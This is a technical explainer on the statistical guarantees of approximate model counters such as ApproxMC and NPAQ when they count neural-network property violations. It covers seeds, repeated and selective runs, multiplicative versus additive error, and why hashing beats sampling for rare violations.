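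ApproxMC does far better here because its large overestimates are extremely rare. To report a number within a factor of 1.8 of 2^50 for a network with 2^20 violations, a round would have to use at least 43 constraints. That would require the cell left after 42 constraints to hold at least 73 violations, when the average is 2^20/2^42, or 2^-22. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a cell that large is at most 2^-22/73, or about 3 in a billion. For the median to be this wrong, at least five of the nine rounds would have to make such an error. With these numbers, a report near 2^50 makes it nearly certain that the inspector has one of the ten bad networks.

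The inspector's near-certainty comes from the prior and the way the algorithm works, and ε and δ alone could not justify it. Someone with no prior can still use the range from c/1.8 to 1.8c, as long as they read the 80% as the method's success rate.

For counts up to 72, the question does not come up, because ApproxMC returns the exact number without flipping a coin.

### Seeds and repeated runs

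A program usually uses a pseudorandom number generator instead of flipping real coins. The generator is a procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of bits that look random. SEI's *MSC32-C. Properly seed pseudorandom number generators*, a rule for C programmers, notes that a generator started from the same seed produces the same sequence in every run.

Running the counter twice on the same formula with the same seed and software produces the same constraints and the same estimate. The second run is a useful check that the first was reported honestly, but it doesn't increase the confidence, because if the first estimate was outside the tolerance, the second is too.

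Users can easily reuse a seed without noticing. PySAT's *ApproxMC model counter*, a Python interface to ApproxMC, sets the seed to 1 by default. Two teams who count the same formula with this default should get the same number, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the count is accurate. ApproxMC's own Python package also accepts a seed, but its documentation does not state the default. The README's command-line example sets the seed with "--seed 5", and the log prints the seed used, so readers can check whether two runs used different seeds.

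Strictly speaking, the result of a run with a fixed seed is not random, because the formula determines it. It is still reasonable to treat seed 1 as randomly drawn if nobody chose the network or the property with that seed in mind.

The documentation can also lead a user to ask for the wrong confidence. The README describes δ as the probability that the result is within tolerance, but in the theorem δ bounds the probability that it is outside. PySAT's page gives the correct inequality, but its code examples set delta to 0.9 and 0.95, as if delta were the confidence level. By that inequality, these settings guarantee only 10% and 5% confidence, and a user who wants 95% has to set delta to 0.05. With either example setting, the counter's rule for choosing the number of rounds stops at one, because a single round already misses with probability at most 0.36.

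Repeated runs with different seeds add information, provided that the user decides beforehand how many to do and how to combine them. If each run misses with probability at most 0.2, the median of three independent runs misses with probability at most 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. The three runs take 27 rounds in total. A single run with δ = 0.1 takes only 21 and has a better bound, so lowering δ is simpler.

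### Many counts at once

Baluta and colleagues ran NPAQ on 1,056 formulas, with a limit of 24 hours each, and obtained counts for 1,025 of them. Each of these counts has the same guarantee, with δ = 0.2, so on average up to 0.2 × 1,025 = 205 of them could be outside the tolerance. The small example above suggests that the real number could be much lower. But there is no useful guarantee that every count is within the tolerance. If each run missed with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the probability that all 1,025 counts were within the tolerance would be about 10^-99.

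The union bound gives a simple remedy. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For all 1,025 counts to be within tolerance at once with probability at least 80%, it is enough to run each with

δ = 0.2/1,025 ≈ 0.000195.

For 95%, the value is 0.05/1,025, or about 0.000049. If each round has at most a 0.36 chance of a miss, the binomial calculation gives 155 rounds per formula for the first value and 187 for the second, compared with nine at δ = 0.2.

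That takes a lot of computing time, but less than one might expect from the size of δ. When the same researchers lowered δ from 0.2 to 0.01 on a fairness query about race, with ε = 0.1, the time rose from 3.10 to 14.68 hours. For gender it rose from 3.23 to 15.48 hours. The query about marital status took 8.79 hours at δ = 0.2 and did not finish within 24 hours at 0.01.

The union bound holds even if the runs are not independent. This is useful when all runs use the same default seed, because the counter may then draw the same constraints for every network with the same number of input bits. The expected number of misses is still at most 205, provided the shared seed was drawn at random. But the misses could cluster, with very few for most seeds and a great many for some.

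Averaging many counts raises the same problem. NPAQ's robustness results are averages over 30 test images, each with its own formula. Thirty counts at δ = 0.2 do not give their average an 80% guarantee. If all 30 counts are within a factor of 1.8 of their true values, so is their average. Setting δ = 0.2/30, or about 0.0067, for each count ensures this with at least 80% confidence.

Large batches are common. According to Pote, Meel and Yang, in *Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting*, many demanding applications make thousands of counting queries.

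For a given formula, the probability that a run finishes in time and misses is at most δ, but the share of misses among the runs that finish can be higher. If only half of all seeds finish within 24 hours and all the misses are among them, up to 40% of the finished runs could be wrong at δ = 0.2. Restarting with new seeds until a run finishes samples only from the finished runs, so it has the same higher miss rate. For the 31 formulas that NPAQ did not solve, a longer time limit is therefore safer than trying new seeds.

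### Choosing the result after seeing it

Suppose a developer runs the counter ten times with different seeds and publishes the lowest count. Each run has at most a 20% chance of falling outside the error bound, but choosing the lowest favours runs that are too low. The only general guarantee is that the published count is within the bound if all ten counts are. If each run misses with probability 0.2, the chance that all ten are within the bound is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

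The same thing happens when somebody counts once for each of several networks and reports the best one. In the trojan experiments, Baluta and colleagues trained each attacked network for 1, 10 and 30 rounds and marked the version with the highest count as the most successful attack. For a network with two hidden layers and target label 9, the estimated success rates were 0.15%, 0.38% and 0.44%. The last two differ by a factor of only 1.16, so another seed could have reversed their order. Baluta and colleagues also suggest using the counts to choose a model for deployment. Their example, a retrained version of the largest network, averaged 549 misclassified images, the fewest of that network's five versions.

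Choosing the network with the lowest count tends to select one whose count happened to be an underestimate. With five versions and δ = 0.2, the union bound on the winner's failure probability is 5 × 0.2 = 1, which gives no guarantee, even before accounting for the 30 images behind each average.

The developer can repair this by dividing δ by the number of candidates before counting, so that all the counts are likely to be within their error bounds, including the one for the chosen network. Alternatively, the developer can choose a network first, then count it again with new random bits and report the second count. That count has its full guarantee because the choice was made before the new bits were drawn. Machine learning researchers similarly evaluate a model on a separate test set that played no part in selecting it.

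### When an interested party picks the seed

A company that sells a network has a reason to prefer a low count. If it picks the seed, it can try a thousand seeds and publish the lowest count with its seed. An auditor who repeats the run with that seed will get the same number, so the repeat will not reveal that the company tried other seeds.

For many networks, searching through seeds would gain the company little. In the example with 2^50 violations, a round that stops at 44 constraints misses on the low side only if it finds fewer than 36 violations, about three and a half standard deviations below the average of 64. If cell sizes roughly follow a bell curve, five of the nine rounds would miss this way for fewer than one seed in a trillion. The company could still get a number about 15 to 20% too low by choosing the best of a thousand seeds. But the general theorem is much weaker. It allows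 up to one seed in five to be bad, and a company that finds a formula with that many bad seeds needs only a handful of attempts to hit one.

Someone who knows the seed before choosing the network can build one for which the count is wrong. In the 100-input case with a seed of 1, for example, they can write down the first ten constraints from each of five rounds and build a network that violates the property exactly on the inputs satisfying all 50. Such a network exists because neurons can compute the parity of a subset of the inputs. They test whether the subset has at least one 1, at least two, and so on, and their outputs are added with alternating signs. Fifty constraints normally leave 2^50 of the 2^100 inputs, so N = 2^50.

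In each of the five rounds, the first ten constraints remove no violations. The round therefore needs about 54 constraints instead of 44 to get down to 64 violations, and it returns 64 × 2^54, which is 1,024 times too high. Because five of the nine rounds are too high, the median is too high as well. With independently drawn bits, the same network gets a correct count with probability at least 80%, like any other. An attacker who wants the count to be too low can do the same with violations that fail the early constraints.

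The random bits must therefore be drawn after the formula is fixed, from a source that none of the interested parties controls. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser used this order in a 1980s protocol for convincing someone that a set is large. Suppose a tester claims that a network has at least 2^50 violations. The checker draws 44 random constraints and asks for a violation that satisfies all of them. If the claim is true, at least 64 violations do so on average, and the tester can almost always produce one. If there are only 2^30 violations, the chance that any of them satisfies all 44 constraints is at most 1 in 16,384. If the tester could pick the constraints, one known violation would be enough to pass the check, because it is easy to write 44 constraints that a known input satisfies.

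An auditor who wants to know whether somebody chose the bits has to ask how and when they were produced, because inspecting them afterwards cannot settle it. Every list of 89,991 fair flips is equally likely, including the lists that lead to a miss. *Randomness tests* notes more generally that probability theory has no notion of an individual random object, so no sequence of n fair coin tosses is more random than any other.

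### Bits that are not quite random

The theorem assumes fair and independent flips, but pseudorandom bits are not strictly fair or independent. A 32-bit seed can produce at most 2^32 lists of flips, a tiny fraction of the 2^89,991 in the probability space. The proof does not rule out that most of those 2^32 lists are bad.

There is a good argument that the counter will not miss much more often with a cryptographic generator than with true coin flips. These generators are designed so that no efficient test can tell their output from true flips. If the counter missed much more often with such a generator on a formula with a known count, running the counter would be such a test. The argument applies only to formulas that the solver handles reasonably fast, and it rests on the unproven assumption that the generator is secure. Simple generators offer less protection. RANDU, which IBM supplied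 in the 1960s, fails most tests that look at its output three numbers at a time.

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* handles this problem by explicitly assuming that the random bits are good. The proof and the certificate checker cover the algorithm and its results under that assumption, an approach the paper calls "verification modulo randomness". The user obtains the bits from a trusted source and gives the same bits to the counter and the checker, so even a faulty or malicious counter cannot pick convenient constraints and present them as random.

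The work also uncovered a flaw in ApproxMC itself, which sampled slightly biased bits. The developers have since fixed this. The paper does not report the size of the bias, but to illustrate the scale with an invented example, suppose a program draws a whole number from 0 to 1,000 at random and includes an input bit in the constraint if the number is below 500. The probability of including the bit is then 500/1,001, slightly less than one half.

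A bias of this size is hard to detect, because over 89,991 flips it produces about 45 fewer ones than expected, while chance alone typically shifts the total by 150. It would also do little harm. If the choice between odd and even stays fair, each violation still lands in the cell with the right probability, and the bias affects only the independence of pairs. For 100 input bits, the variance of the cell size then exceeds its mean by less than 0.01%, whatever the set of violations. The bound on the probability of a miss at δ = 0.2 is 0.189, so the guarantee would still hold with this extra variance. However, the published theorem did not strictly apply to the program people were running, and this calculation assumes that the bias is known and the flips are otherwise independent.

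Dependence between flips could do much more damage. If a faulty generator makes the tenth constraint of each round a copy of the ninth, the tenth removes nothing and the estimate doubles, which is outside a tolerance of 0.8. All nine rounds have the same error, so taking the median does not remove it. If the generator restarts from the same seed for each round, the nine estimates are identical, and the bound on the chance of a miss goes back to 36%, the bound for a single round.

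## Multiplicative error compared with additive error

The default guarantee limits the estimate to within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. Testing the network on random inputs usually gives a limit on the difference instead, for example that the measured violation fraction is within 0.01 of the true one. Which limit is more useful depends on how common violations are and what the user wants to conclude from the estimate.

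### Converting one error into the other

Chistikov, Dimitrova and Majumdar (2014), in *Approximate Counting in SMT and Value Estimation for Probabilistic Programs*, define both kinds of error for counting problems. Write p for the true violation fraction and p̂ for its estimate. With probability at least 1 - δ,

- an additive error of at most η means p - η ≤ p̂ ≤ p + η;
- a multiplicative error of at most ε means p/(1+ε) ≤ p̂ ≤ (1+ε)·p.

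A multiplicative guarantee implies an additive one. The estimate is off by at most εp, and p is at most 1, so the error is at most ε.

An additive error bound η implies a multiplicative one only when p is large compared with η. The lowest estimate the additive bound allows is p - η, which is at least p/(1+ε) only if η ≤ p·ε/(1+ε). For ε = 0.8, η can be at most about 0.444p. If p is positive but smaller than η, an estimate of 0 satisfies the additive bound but is not within any factor of p.

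Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent draws, gives the number of random inputs that an additive guarantee requires. The probability that the fraction measured on n inputs is off by η or more is at most 2·exp(-2nη²), so it is enough to draw

n = ln(2/δ) / (2η²).

For η = 0.01 and δ = 0.2, this is 2.3026/0.0002, or 11,513 inputs. The formula does not contain p, the number of input bits or the size of the network. The same 11,513 runs are enough for a violation fraction of one half and for one of 2^-50, but they are much more informative in the first case:

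| True fraction p | Estimates within 0.01 | Estimates within a factor of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.167 to 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.0056 to 0.018 |
| 2^-50 (8.9 × 10^-16) | 0 to 0.01 | 4.9 × 10^-16 to 1.6 × 10^-15 |

At p = 0.3, sampling is clearly better because it can distinguish a network that fails on 30% of inputs from one that fails on 35%. The counter's default guarantee is too loose to do this. To match an additive error of 0.01 here, the counter would need ε = 1/30, which would raise its threshold from 72 violations per cell to about 9,760.

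At p = 2^-50, the chance that any of the 11,513 inputs is a violation is about 1 in 100 billion, so the tester almost certainly reports 0. If one were a violation, the tester would report 1/11,513, which is within 0.01 of p but about 98 billion times too high. For any p, the counter's estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of p with probability at least 80%.

With these settings, sampling gives the tighter range when p is above 0.0225, and the counter does when p is below 0.0125. Reducing η does not make sampling practical for very rare violations. By Hoeffding's formula, an additive error of 0.8 × 2^-50 would require 2.3 × 10^30 draws, which is more than the 2^100 inputs of the example network. For this reason, Chistikov and colleagues call the two methods complementary, with hashing better for fractions close to zero and sampling better for other fractions.

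### Counting the safe inputs instead

If a sample estimates the violation fraction to within 0.01, it also estimates the fraction of safe inputs to within 0.01, because the two fractions add up to 1. A multiplicative guarantee on one fraction does not generally give the same guarantee on the other.

For the network with 2^100 inputs and 2^50 violations, counting the violations at ε = 0.8 gives their number to within a factor of 1.8. Counting the safe inputs instead might give the estimate 2^100, which is almost exactly right. That estimate would also be within tolerance for a network with only 2^100/1.8 safe inputs, or 55.6% of the total, so the guarantee is consistent with violations on up to about 44% of inputs. With the lowest estimate within tolerance, that figure would rise to 69%.

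Subtracting the estimated safe count from 2^100 does not give a useful violation count, because the permitted error in the safe count is far larger than the number of violations. To resolve 2^50 violations this way, ε would have to be about 2^-50. The threshold would then be about 9.84 × 2^100, so the counter would have to list every safe input.

The same asymmetry appears in complexity theory. The negation of a CNF formula is easy to write in disjunctive normal form (DNF), as a list of "and" terms joined by "or", so an exact count for one formula gives an exact count for the other by subtraction. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013), which introduced ApproxMC, notes that no efficient conversion of this kind is known for approximate counts. Richard Karp and Michael Luby had already found a fast randomized algorithm that approximates DNF counts without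 a SAT solver. If a relative guarantee carried over to the complement, their algorithm would also approximate CNF counts. It would then reveal whether a CNF formula has any solution, and nobody knows a fast general method for that.

### Fairness: changed and unchanged predictions

The fairness experiments of Baluta and colleagues involve the same choice. Their networks predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. For each network they compare pairs of records that differ only in one sensitive attribute, such as "Married" or "Divorced", and they count three kinds of pair:

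- P3: the prediction stays the same.
- P4: the prediction changes from high to low.
- P5: the prediction changes from low to high.

For the network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, the marital status queries gave 89.22% of predictions unchanged, 10.78% changed in one direction and 0.00% changed in the other. The count of unchanged predictions (P3) alone guarantees that at least 89.22/1.8 = 49.6% stay the same, so up to 50.4% might change. The counts of changed predictions give a much narrower range for the share that changes, from 10.78/1.8 = 6.0% to 10.78 × 1.8 = 19.4%. Because this range depends on two counts, the confidence that both are within tolerance is at least 60%, or 80% if the user halves δ for each.

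Baluta and colleagues report that changing the sensitive attribute changes the prediction for 19% of all possible inputs. Averaged over four networks and three attributes, the P3 estimates come to 81.1% unchanged, and the P4 and P5 estimates together come to 19.3% changed. The two averages agree, but the P3 counts allow a wider range of error. If all the P3 counts are within tolerance, the average share of changed predictions could be anywhere from 0 to 55%. If all the P4 and P5 counts are within tolerance, the share is between 10.7% and 34.7%. An analyst who wants to report how often a network's prediction changes should therefore count the changes directly.

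The three true percentages for a network and attribute must add up to 100%, which provides a rough check on the estimates. In the twelve cases, the estimates add up to between 98.4% and 103.1%. Sums this close to 100% would be surprising if the large counts were often off by a factor close to 1.8.

### Putting two networks in order

Suppose the counter returns c1 for one network and c2 for another, and c2 is larger. The second network certainly has more violations if the smallest N2 consistent with c2, which is c2/(1+ε), exceeds the largest N1 consistent with c1, which is (1+ε)·c1. This happens when

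c2/c1 > (1+ε)².

For ε = 0.8, the ratio of the two estimates has to exceed 3.24. The conclusion also requires both estimates to be within tolerance, which has a probability of at least 1 - 2δ by the union bound. At the default δ = 0.2, that probability is at least 60%, or at least 64% if the two runs use independent random bits.

This test can miss even a large true difference. If both estimates err towards each other, their ratio can be 3.24 times smaller than the true ratio, so the true counts must differ by a factor of more than 3.24², or about 10.5, before the guarantee ensures that the test will detect the difference.

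In NPAQ's trojan experiments on the network with 100 hidden neurons and target label 0, the estimated success rate of the attack was 39.06% after one round of training, 13.67% after ten and 5.76% after thirty. The first rate is 6.8 times the last, so the guarantee supports the conclusion that the attack became less successful over all possible images. The rate fell by factors of only 2.9 and 2.4 in the two intermediate steps, so the guarantee does not establish either decrease separately.

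The direction of a bias is another comparison, this time between the P4 and P5 counts for one network. Baluta and colleagues report that all four networks lean the same way on marital status. The ratios of the larger count to the smaller are 3.6, 4.9 and 5.0 for three networks, and for the fourth the smaller count rounds to zero. Each of these comparisons passes the test. For gender only one network out of four does, with a ratio of 4.4, and for race none does, since the largest ratio is 3.0. The paper's statements about which way each network leans on race therefore have no support from the guarantee alone. (Its text also reads the table's two directions one way for marital status and the opposite way for the other attributes, so it is safer to rely on the sizes than on the labels.)

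Assuming that 20% of estimates miss is about right for at least one counter. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2017) introduced STAC in *A New Probabilistic Algorithm for Approximate Model Counting*. STAC also uses XOR constraints but only checks whether each cell is empty. It stops as soon as its statistics appear to meet the requested tolerance, and its accuracy rests on an equation that Ge and colleagues could not prove. They ran it 100 times on each of 20 formulas with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. For each formula, between 75 and 91 of the 100 estimates were within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. Overall, 1,652 of the 2,000 estimates (82.6%) were within that factor. Two such estimates would both be within tolerance only about 68% of the time.

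ApproxMC does more computation per run and is usually far more accurate than its guarantee. Meel compared ApproxMC2 with an exact counter on formulas the exact counter could handle. Every estimate was within the tolerance of 0.8, and the geometric mean of the observed error was 0.021. Someone who wants to rank two networks whose counts differ by less than a factor of 3.24 has to rely on this observed accuracy rather than the guarantee.

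### Are hardened networks more robust?

Baluta and colleagues emphasize their comparison involving adversarial training most. Adversarial training retrains a network on slightly altered images so that it learns to resist them. Earlier research had suggested that plain BNNs may be more robust than adversarially trained ones, and NPAQ's counts seemed to confirm this.

They tried two defences on each of four networks. For one, they generated the altered images in advance and added them to the training set. For the other, they generated the images during retraining and replaced half of each batch with them. They counted the misclassified images within two pixel flips of a test image after one round of retraining and after five. Each entry below is the average over the same 30 test images. The number in brackets is the hardened network's average divided by the plain network's.

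| Neurons per hidden layer | Plain | Defence 1, round 1 | Defence 1, round 5 | Defence 2, round 1 | Defence 2, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 561 | 942 (1.68) | 776 (1.38) | 615 (1.10) | 960 (1.71) |
| 50, 20 | 789 | 1,063 (1.35) | 1,249 (1.58) | 664 (0.84) | 932 (1.18) |
| 100, 50 | 518 | 639 (1.23) | 431 (0.83) | 961 (1.86) | 804 (1.55) |
| 200, 100, 100 | 664 | 607 (0.91) | 890 (1.34) | 549 (0.83) | 619 (0.93) |

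In 11 of the 16 cases, the hardened network has the higher average. Baluta and colleagues say these "sound estimates" let one confirm that the plain networks are more robust in those cases.

The guarantee does not confirm any of these differences, because the largest ratio is 1.86, below the 3.24 needed. For example, the average estimate is 561 for the plain network and 942 for the hardened one. If all the counts behind these averages are within tolerance, the true average is between 312 and 1,010 for the plain network and between 523 and 1,696 for the hardened one. These ranges overlap, so either network could have more misclassified images.

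Even these ranges lack the usual 80% confidence, because one comparison depends on 60 separate counts. Reaching 80% confidence overall would require δ = 0.2/60, or about 0.0033, for each count.

The plain networks cannot be ordered among themselves either. Across the perturbation sizes that Baluta and colleagues tested, from two to five flips, the largest ratio between two plain networks' averages is 1.74. That ratio comes from the five-flip test, in which NPAQ ran out of time on 17 of the 30 images for the largest network, so the two averages don't cover the same images.

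The counter's usual accuracy can still support the claim about 11 networks. If NPAQ's estimates are typically within a few percent, as ApproxMC2's were in Meel's tests, then the difference between 561 and 942 is almost certainly real. The differences between 561 and 615 and between 664 and 619 are less certain. This argument relies on experience with other formulas, so it doesn't prove the claim.

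Lowering the tolerance to ε = 0.1 would reduce the required ratio to 1.21. If runs at that tolerance, with a small enough δ, had produced the same averages, nine of the 16 comparisons would meet that ratio, and the hardened network is worse in all nine. The five cases in which hardening seemed to help would remain undecided.

At ε = 0.047, the counter's threshold exceeds 5,051, the number of images within two flips of a test image, so the counter would list every violation and return exact counts. Running the table's 20 networks on every image within two flips of each of the 30 test images would give the same counts and take only about three million runs.

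Exact counts would establish which of these networks misclassify more images near these 30 test images, but not whether adversarial training generally makes BNNs less robust. The 16 hardened networks are two snapshots from each of only eight retraining runs, and each plain network is the baseline for four comparisons. Even if the 16 comparisons were independent and hardening made no difference on average, the hardened network would be less robust in 11 or more of them about 10% of the time.

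### Certifying "at most a fraction θ"

Many requirements have the form "the network fails on at most a fraction θ of inputs". To certify this from a count, the user has to leave room for an underestimate. If T is the number of inputs in the region, the rule is to accept only when

c ≤ θ·T/(1+ε).

When the count is within tolerance, N is at most (1+ε)·c and therefore at most θT. If the network violates the requirement, the rule accepts it with probability at most δ.

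For example, NPAQ estimated that one trojan attack succeeded on 0.19% of images carrying the trigger. Certifying a limit of 0.5% at ε = 0.8 requires an estimate of at most 0.278%, so this network passes. Certifying a limit of 0.3% requires an estimate of at most 0.167%, so the network fails, although its true rate may well be below 0.3%.

A network can therefore fail the test and still meet the requirement. The rule is guaranteed to accept a network with probability at least 1 - δ only if the network's true fraction is at most θ/(1+ε)², which is θ/3.24 at the default tolerance. If the true fraction is between θ/3.24 and θ, the network may pass or fail depending on the estimate. To show that a network violates the requirement, the user needs an estimate above (1+ε)·θT.

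Only underestimates can make the test accept a bad network, so a one-sided guarantee would be enough. In the 2013 paper, Chakraborty and colleagues call tools with such a guarantee bounding counters. An upper-bounding counter returns a number that is at least N with probability 1 - δ, but it doesn't limit how far that number may exceed N. A counter that always returned the total number of inputs would satisfy the definition but certify nothing about the network.

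The lower-bounding counters of the time show how loose such bounds can be. In tests by Ge and colleagues, MBound's lower bounds, at 99% confidence, were around a tenth of the true count. SampleCount's were too low by a factor of ten or more on many formulas, and on a formula with 2.8 × 10^7 solutions it returned a lower bound of 1.1 × 10^29, far above the true count. An (ε, δ) count limits this looseness, because when the count is within tolerance, multiplying it by 1 + ε gives an upper bound that is at most (1 + ε)² times the true count.

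Sampling can also certify a threshold, and for moderate values of θ it takes less computation than counting. If the violation fraction were above θ, the chance that n random inputs all pass would be below (1-θ)^n. For θ = 1% and δ = 0.2, it is therefore enough that 161 random inputs all pass. If all 11,513 inputs from the earlier calculation pass, the same reasoning limits the violation fraction to 0.014%, compared with 1% from Hoeffding's inequality. But for θ = 2^-50, all of 1.8 × 10^15 random inputs would have to pass, while the counter's rule works the same way for any θ.

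The requirement "at least 99% of inputs are safe" is logically the same as "at most 1% are violations", but the user should count the violations, because the error is multiplicative. With ε = 0.8, certifying 99% from a count of safe inputs would require an estimate of at least 1.78 times the total number of inputs. Even an estimate equal to the true count can't certify that more than 55.6% of inputs are safe.

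### Tightening the factor with copies

Stockmeyer's device of joining several copies of a formula can also narrow the tolerance. Since q copies of a formula with N solutions have N^q solutions, an estimate C of their count within a factor of 1 + ε satisfies

N^q/(1+ε) ≤ C ≤ (1+ε)·N^q.

Taking the q-th root of all three terms gives an estimate of N within a factor of (1+ε)^(1/q). The probability stays at 1 - δ, since the root of C is within the new factor exactly when C is within the old one. For ε = 0.8, the results are:

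| Copies | Factor for N | Ratio needed to order two networks | Threshold for the same factor without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.24 | 72 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.80 | 190 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.48 | 366 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1,235 |
| 12 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 4,512 |

Chistikov and colleagues use this method in their counter and illustrate it on the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors, and the player picks door 1 and then switches. The formula "the car is not behind door 1" has two solutions. They joined 12 copies of it into one formula, which has 2^12 = 4,096 solutions. For each number of hash constraints, they tested 62 randomly constrained versions of the joined formula. With 12 constraints, 48 of the 62 versions had a solution, and with 13 only 21 did.

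From this switch they conclude, with probability at least 99%, that the joined formula has between 0.17 × 2^12 and 11.66 × 2^12 solutions. That range is very wide, but taking the twelfth root puts the original formula's count between 1.73 and 2.45. Since the count is a whole number, it must be 2 if the range is correct. The run was meant to illustrate the method, and it took 868 solver queries to count the two solutions.

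Copying the network makes the problem harder for the solver. Six copies of the network with 100 input bits together have 600 input bits and 2^300 solutions. A cell of 64 solutions then requires 294 XOR constraints instead of 44, and each constraint involves 300 bits on average instead of 50. With six copies, NPAQ's largest formulas would grow to about 21 million variables and 37 million clauses. In the counter of Chistikov and colleagues, the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/ε and the size of each query in proportion to 1/ε².

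ApproxMC accepts a smaller ε and keeps the formula at its original size. To reach a factor of 1.10, it lists up to 1,235 violations per cell instead of 72, and Baluta and colleagues report that lowering ε from 0.8 to 0.1 took about 16 times as long. When the formula is already hard for the solver, this is usually safer than making copies, because many more calls of similar difficulty are easier to plan for than calls on a formula six times as large. Copies are most useful for counters whose factor is fixed, such as those that only check whether a cell is empty.

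Neither method makes it practical to count safe inputs when violations are rare. Detecting 2^50 violations among 2^100 inputs from the safe count would require a factor of about 1 + 2^-50, and therefore roughly 660 trillion copies.

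## Why the relative guarantee holds for very rare violations

Random sampling can also estimate the violation fraction p to within a factor of 1.8, but the number of runs it needs grows in proportion to 1/p, reaching tens of quadrillions when p is 2^-50. ApproxMC avoids this growth by using a SAT solver to search for violations instead of relying on random inputs to find them. The search can also take very long, so ApproxMC's advantage depends on the network as well as on how rare its violations are.

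### How many random inputs sampling needs

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the 11,513 runs for an additive error of 0.01, ignores p. A relative guarantee needs a bound that takes p into account, and the Chernoff bounds do. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, state them as follows, where n is the number of random inputs, p̂ is the fraction of them that violate the property, and η is a margin between 0 and 1:

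Pr[ p̂ ≥ p + η ] ≤ exp(-nη²/(3p))

Pr[ p̂ ≤ p - η ] ≤ exp(-nη²/(2p))

An estimate within a factor of 1.8 may be too high by 0.8p but too low by only 0.444p. If we use the stricter margin, η = 0.444p, on both sides, the two probabilities add up to at most 2·exp(-0.0658·np). This is 0.2 or less when np is at least 35, which gives

n = 35/p.

The expected number of violations in the sample is np, so the rule requires enough inputs to expect about 35 violations. That means 350 inputs at p = 0.1, 35,000 at p = 0.001 and 3.9 × 10^16 at p = 2^-50, which would take about 1,250 years at a million runs per second.

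The Chernoff bounds overestimate the number of samples needed. For small p, the number of violations drawn approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and a direct calculation shows that an expected number of six is enough for 80% confidence. This cuts the 1,250 years to a little over 200, but the time is still proportional to 1/p.

The rule also requires the tester to know p, which is what the tester wants to estimate. Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross solved this problem with sampling rules that adapt to the results. In the simplest, the tester draws until a fixed number of violations has appeared, then divides that number by the number of draws. Rarer violations make the run longer, but the tester doesn't have to know in advance how rare they are.

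No stopping rule can remove the factor 1/p. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) prove that any method that reaches relative precision ε, measured by average squared relative error, for every p must draw at least about 1/(ε²p) inputs on average as p goes to zero. Stopping after a fixed number of hits achieves this bound.

### Choosing the inputs cleverly does not help

*Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average* (Canetti, Even and Goldreich, 1994) proves that a tester that can run a function on any inputs but cannot look inside it needs on the order of (1/η²)·log(1/δ) runs to estimate the function's average with an additive error of η. This holds even if the tester chooses each input in light of the earlier results. The hard cases are functions whose averages are 1/2 + η and 1/2 - η. The tester's answer depends only on the values it sees and its own coin flips, so it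 can tell the two sets of functions apart only if they produce noticeably different values.

Their bound concerns additive error and fractions near one half, but the same way of reasoning gives a short proof for rare violations. Take one network with no violations and another in which a fraction p of the inputs, placed at random, are violations. A tester with the default guarantee must return exactly 0 for the first network with probability at least 0.8. On the second network, every run gives the same result as on the first until one of them hits a violation. The chance of a hit is at most np, where n is the average number of runs that the tester makes on the first network. The tester therefore returns 0 for the second network with probability at least 0.8 - np. That answer is wrong, and the guarantee allows wrong answers with probability at most 0.2, so

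n ≥ 0.6/p.

This bound holds for every p above zero, including the smallest possible one. With 100 input bits and a single violation, p is 2^-100, so the tester needs at least 0.6 × 2^100 runs on the clean network. A tester who cannot look inside the network can therefore give the full relative guarantee only by trying most of the inputs. Drawing until a fixed number of hits doesn't avoid the problem, because it never stops on a network without violations.

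If a tester draws n random inputs and sees no violation, the result gives an upper limit on p, the fraction of inputs that are violations, but no lower limit. At 80% confidence, the upper limit is about 1.6/n. After 11,513 inputs without a violation, a network with 100 input bits could still have up to about 1.8 × 10^26 violations, or none. Doubling the number of draws halves the limit, but the tester can't rule out a single violation without trying nearly every input.

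### The cell stays the same size

Each XOR constraint halves the violations on average, so the number of constraints in a round depends on N, the number of violations. There are never more than 72 violations to list, whatever the value of N. The table compares this with sampling for a network with 100 input bits.

| Violations | Fraction p | Random inputs needed (35/p) | XOR constraints in a typical round | Average violations in the cell |
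|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^99 | 1/2 | 70 | 93 | 64 |
| 2^90 | 2^-10 | 35,840 | 84 | 64 |
| 2^50 | 2^-50 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 44 | 64 |
| 2^20 | 2^-80 | 4.2 × 10^25 | 14 | 64 |
| 32 | 2^-95 | 1.4 × 10^30 | 0 | all 32 |

In the last row, sampling would need more draws than there are inputs. ApproxMC lists the 32 violations and returns the exact count.

The proof of the guarantee also does not depend on the total number of inputs, because it uses Chebyshev's inequality to bound the error in terms of the average cell size. Adding 900 input bits that have no effect on the network's behaviour would multiply N by 2^900 and leave p unchanged. The counter would then use 900 more constraints and get a cell of the same size.

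On average, the constraints leave violations as rare as before. With 44 constraints, the cell contains 2^56 inputs, or about 7.2 × 10^16, and on average 64 of them are violations. That is still a fraction of 2^-50, so testing random inputs from the cell would work no better than before. The constraints help only by leaving few enough violations for the solver to find and list.

### How a solver finds a rare violation

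An easy case is a network with 100 input bits in which one neuron is connected to the first 50. The neuron has a threshold of 50, so it outputs 1 only when all of those bits are 1. The network violates the property exactly when this neuron outputs 1. The other 50 bits can take any value, so 2^50 of the 2^100 inputs are violations, and a random input is a violation with probability 2^-50.

The solver starts from the violation by setting the neuron's output to 1. The neuron reaches its threshold only if all 50 bits are 1, so the solver sets them all at once. Yang and colleagues built the general form of this step into their solver. If a neuron with n inputs and threshold k must output 1, and n - k of its inputs are already 0, then all the others must be 1. Only the XOR constraints on the 50 free bits remain. These are linear equations, which the solver handles with a form of Gaussian elimination.

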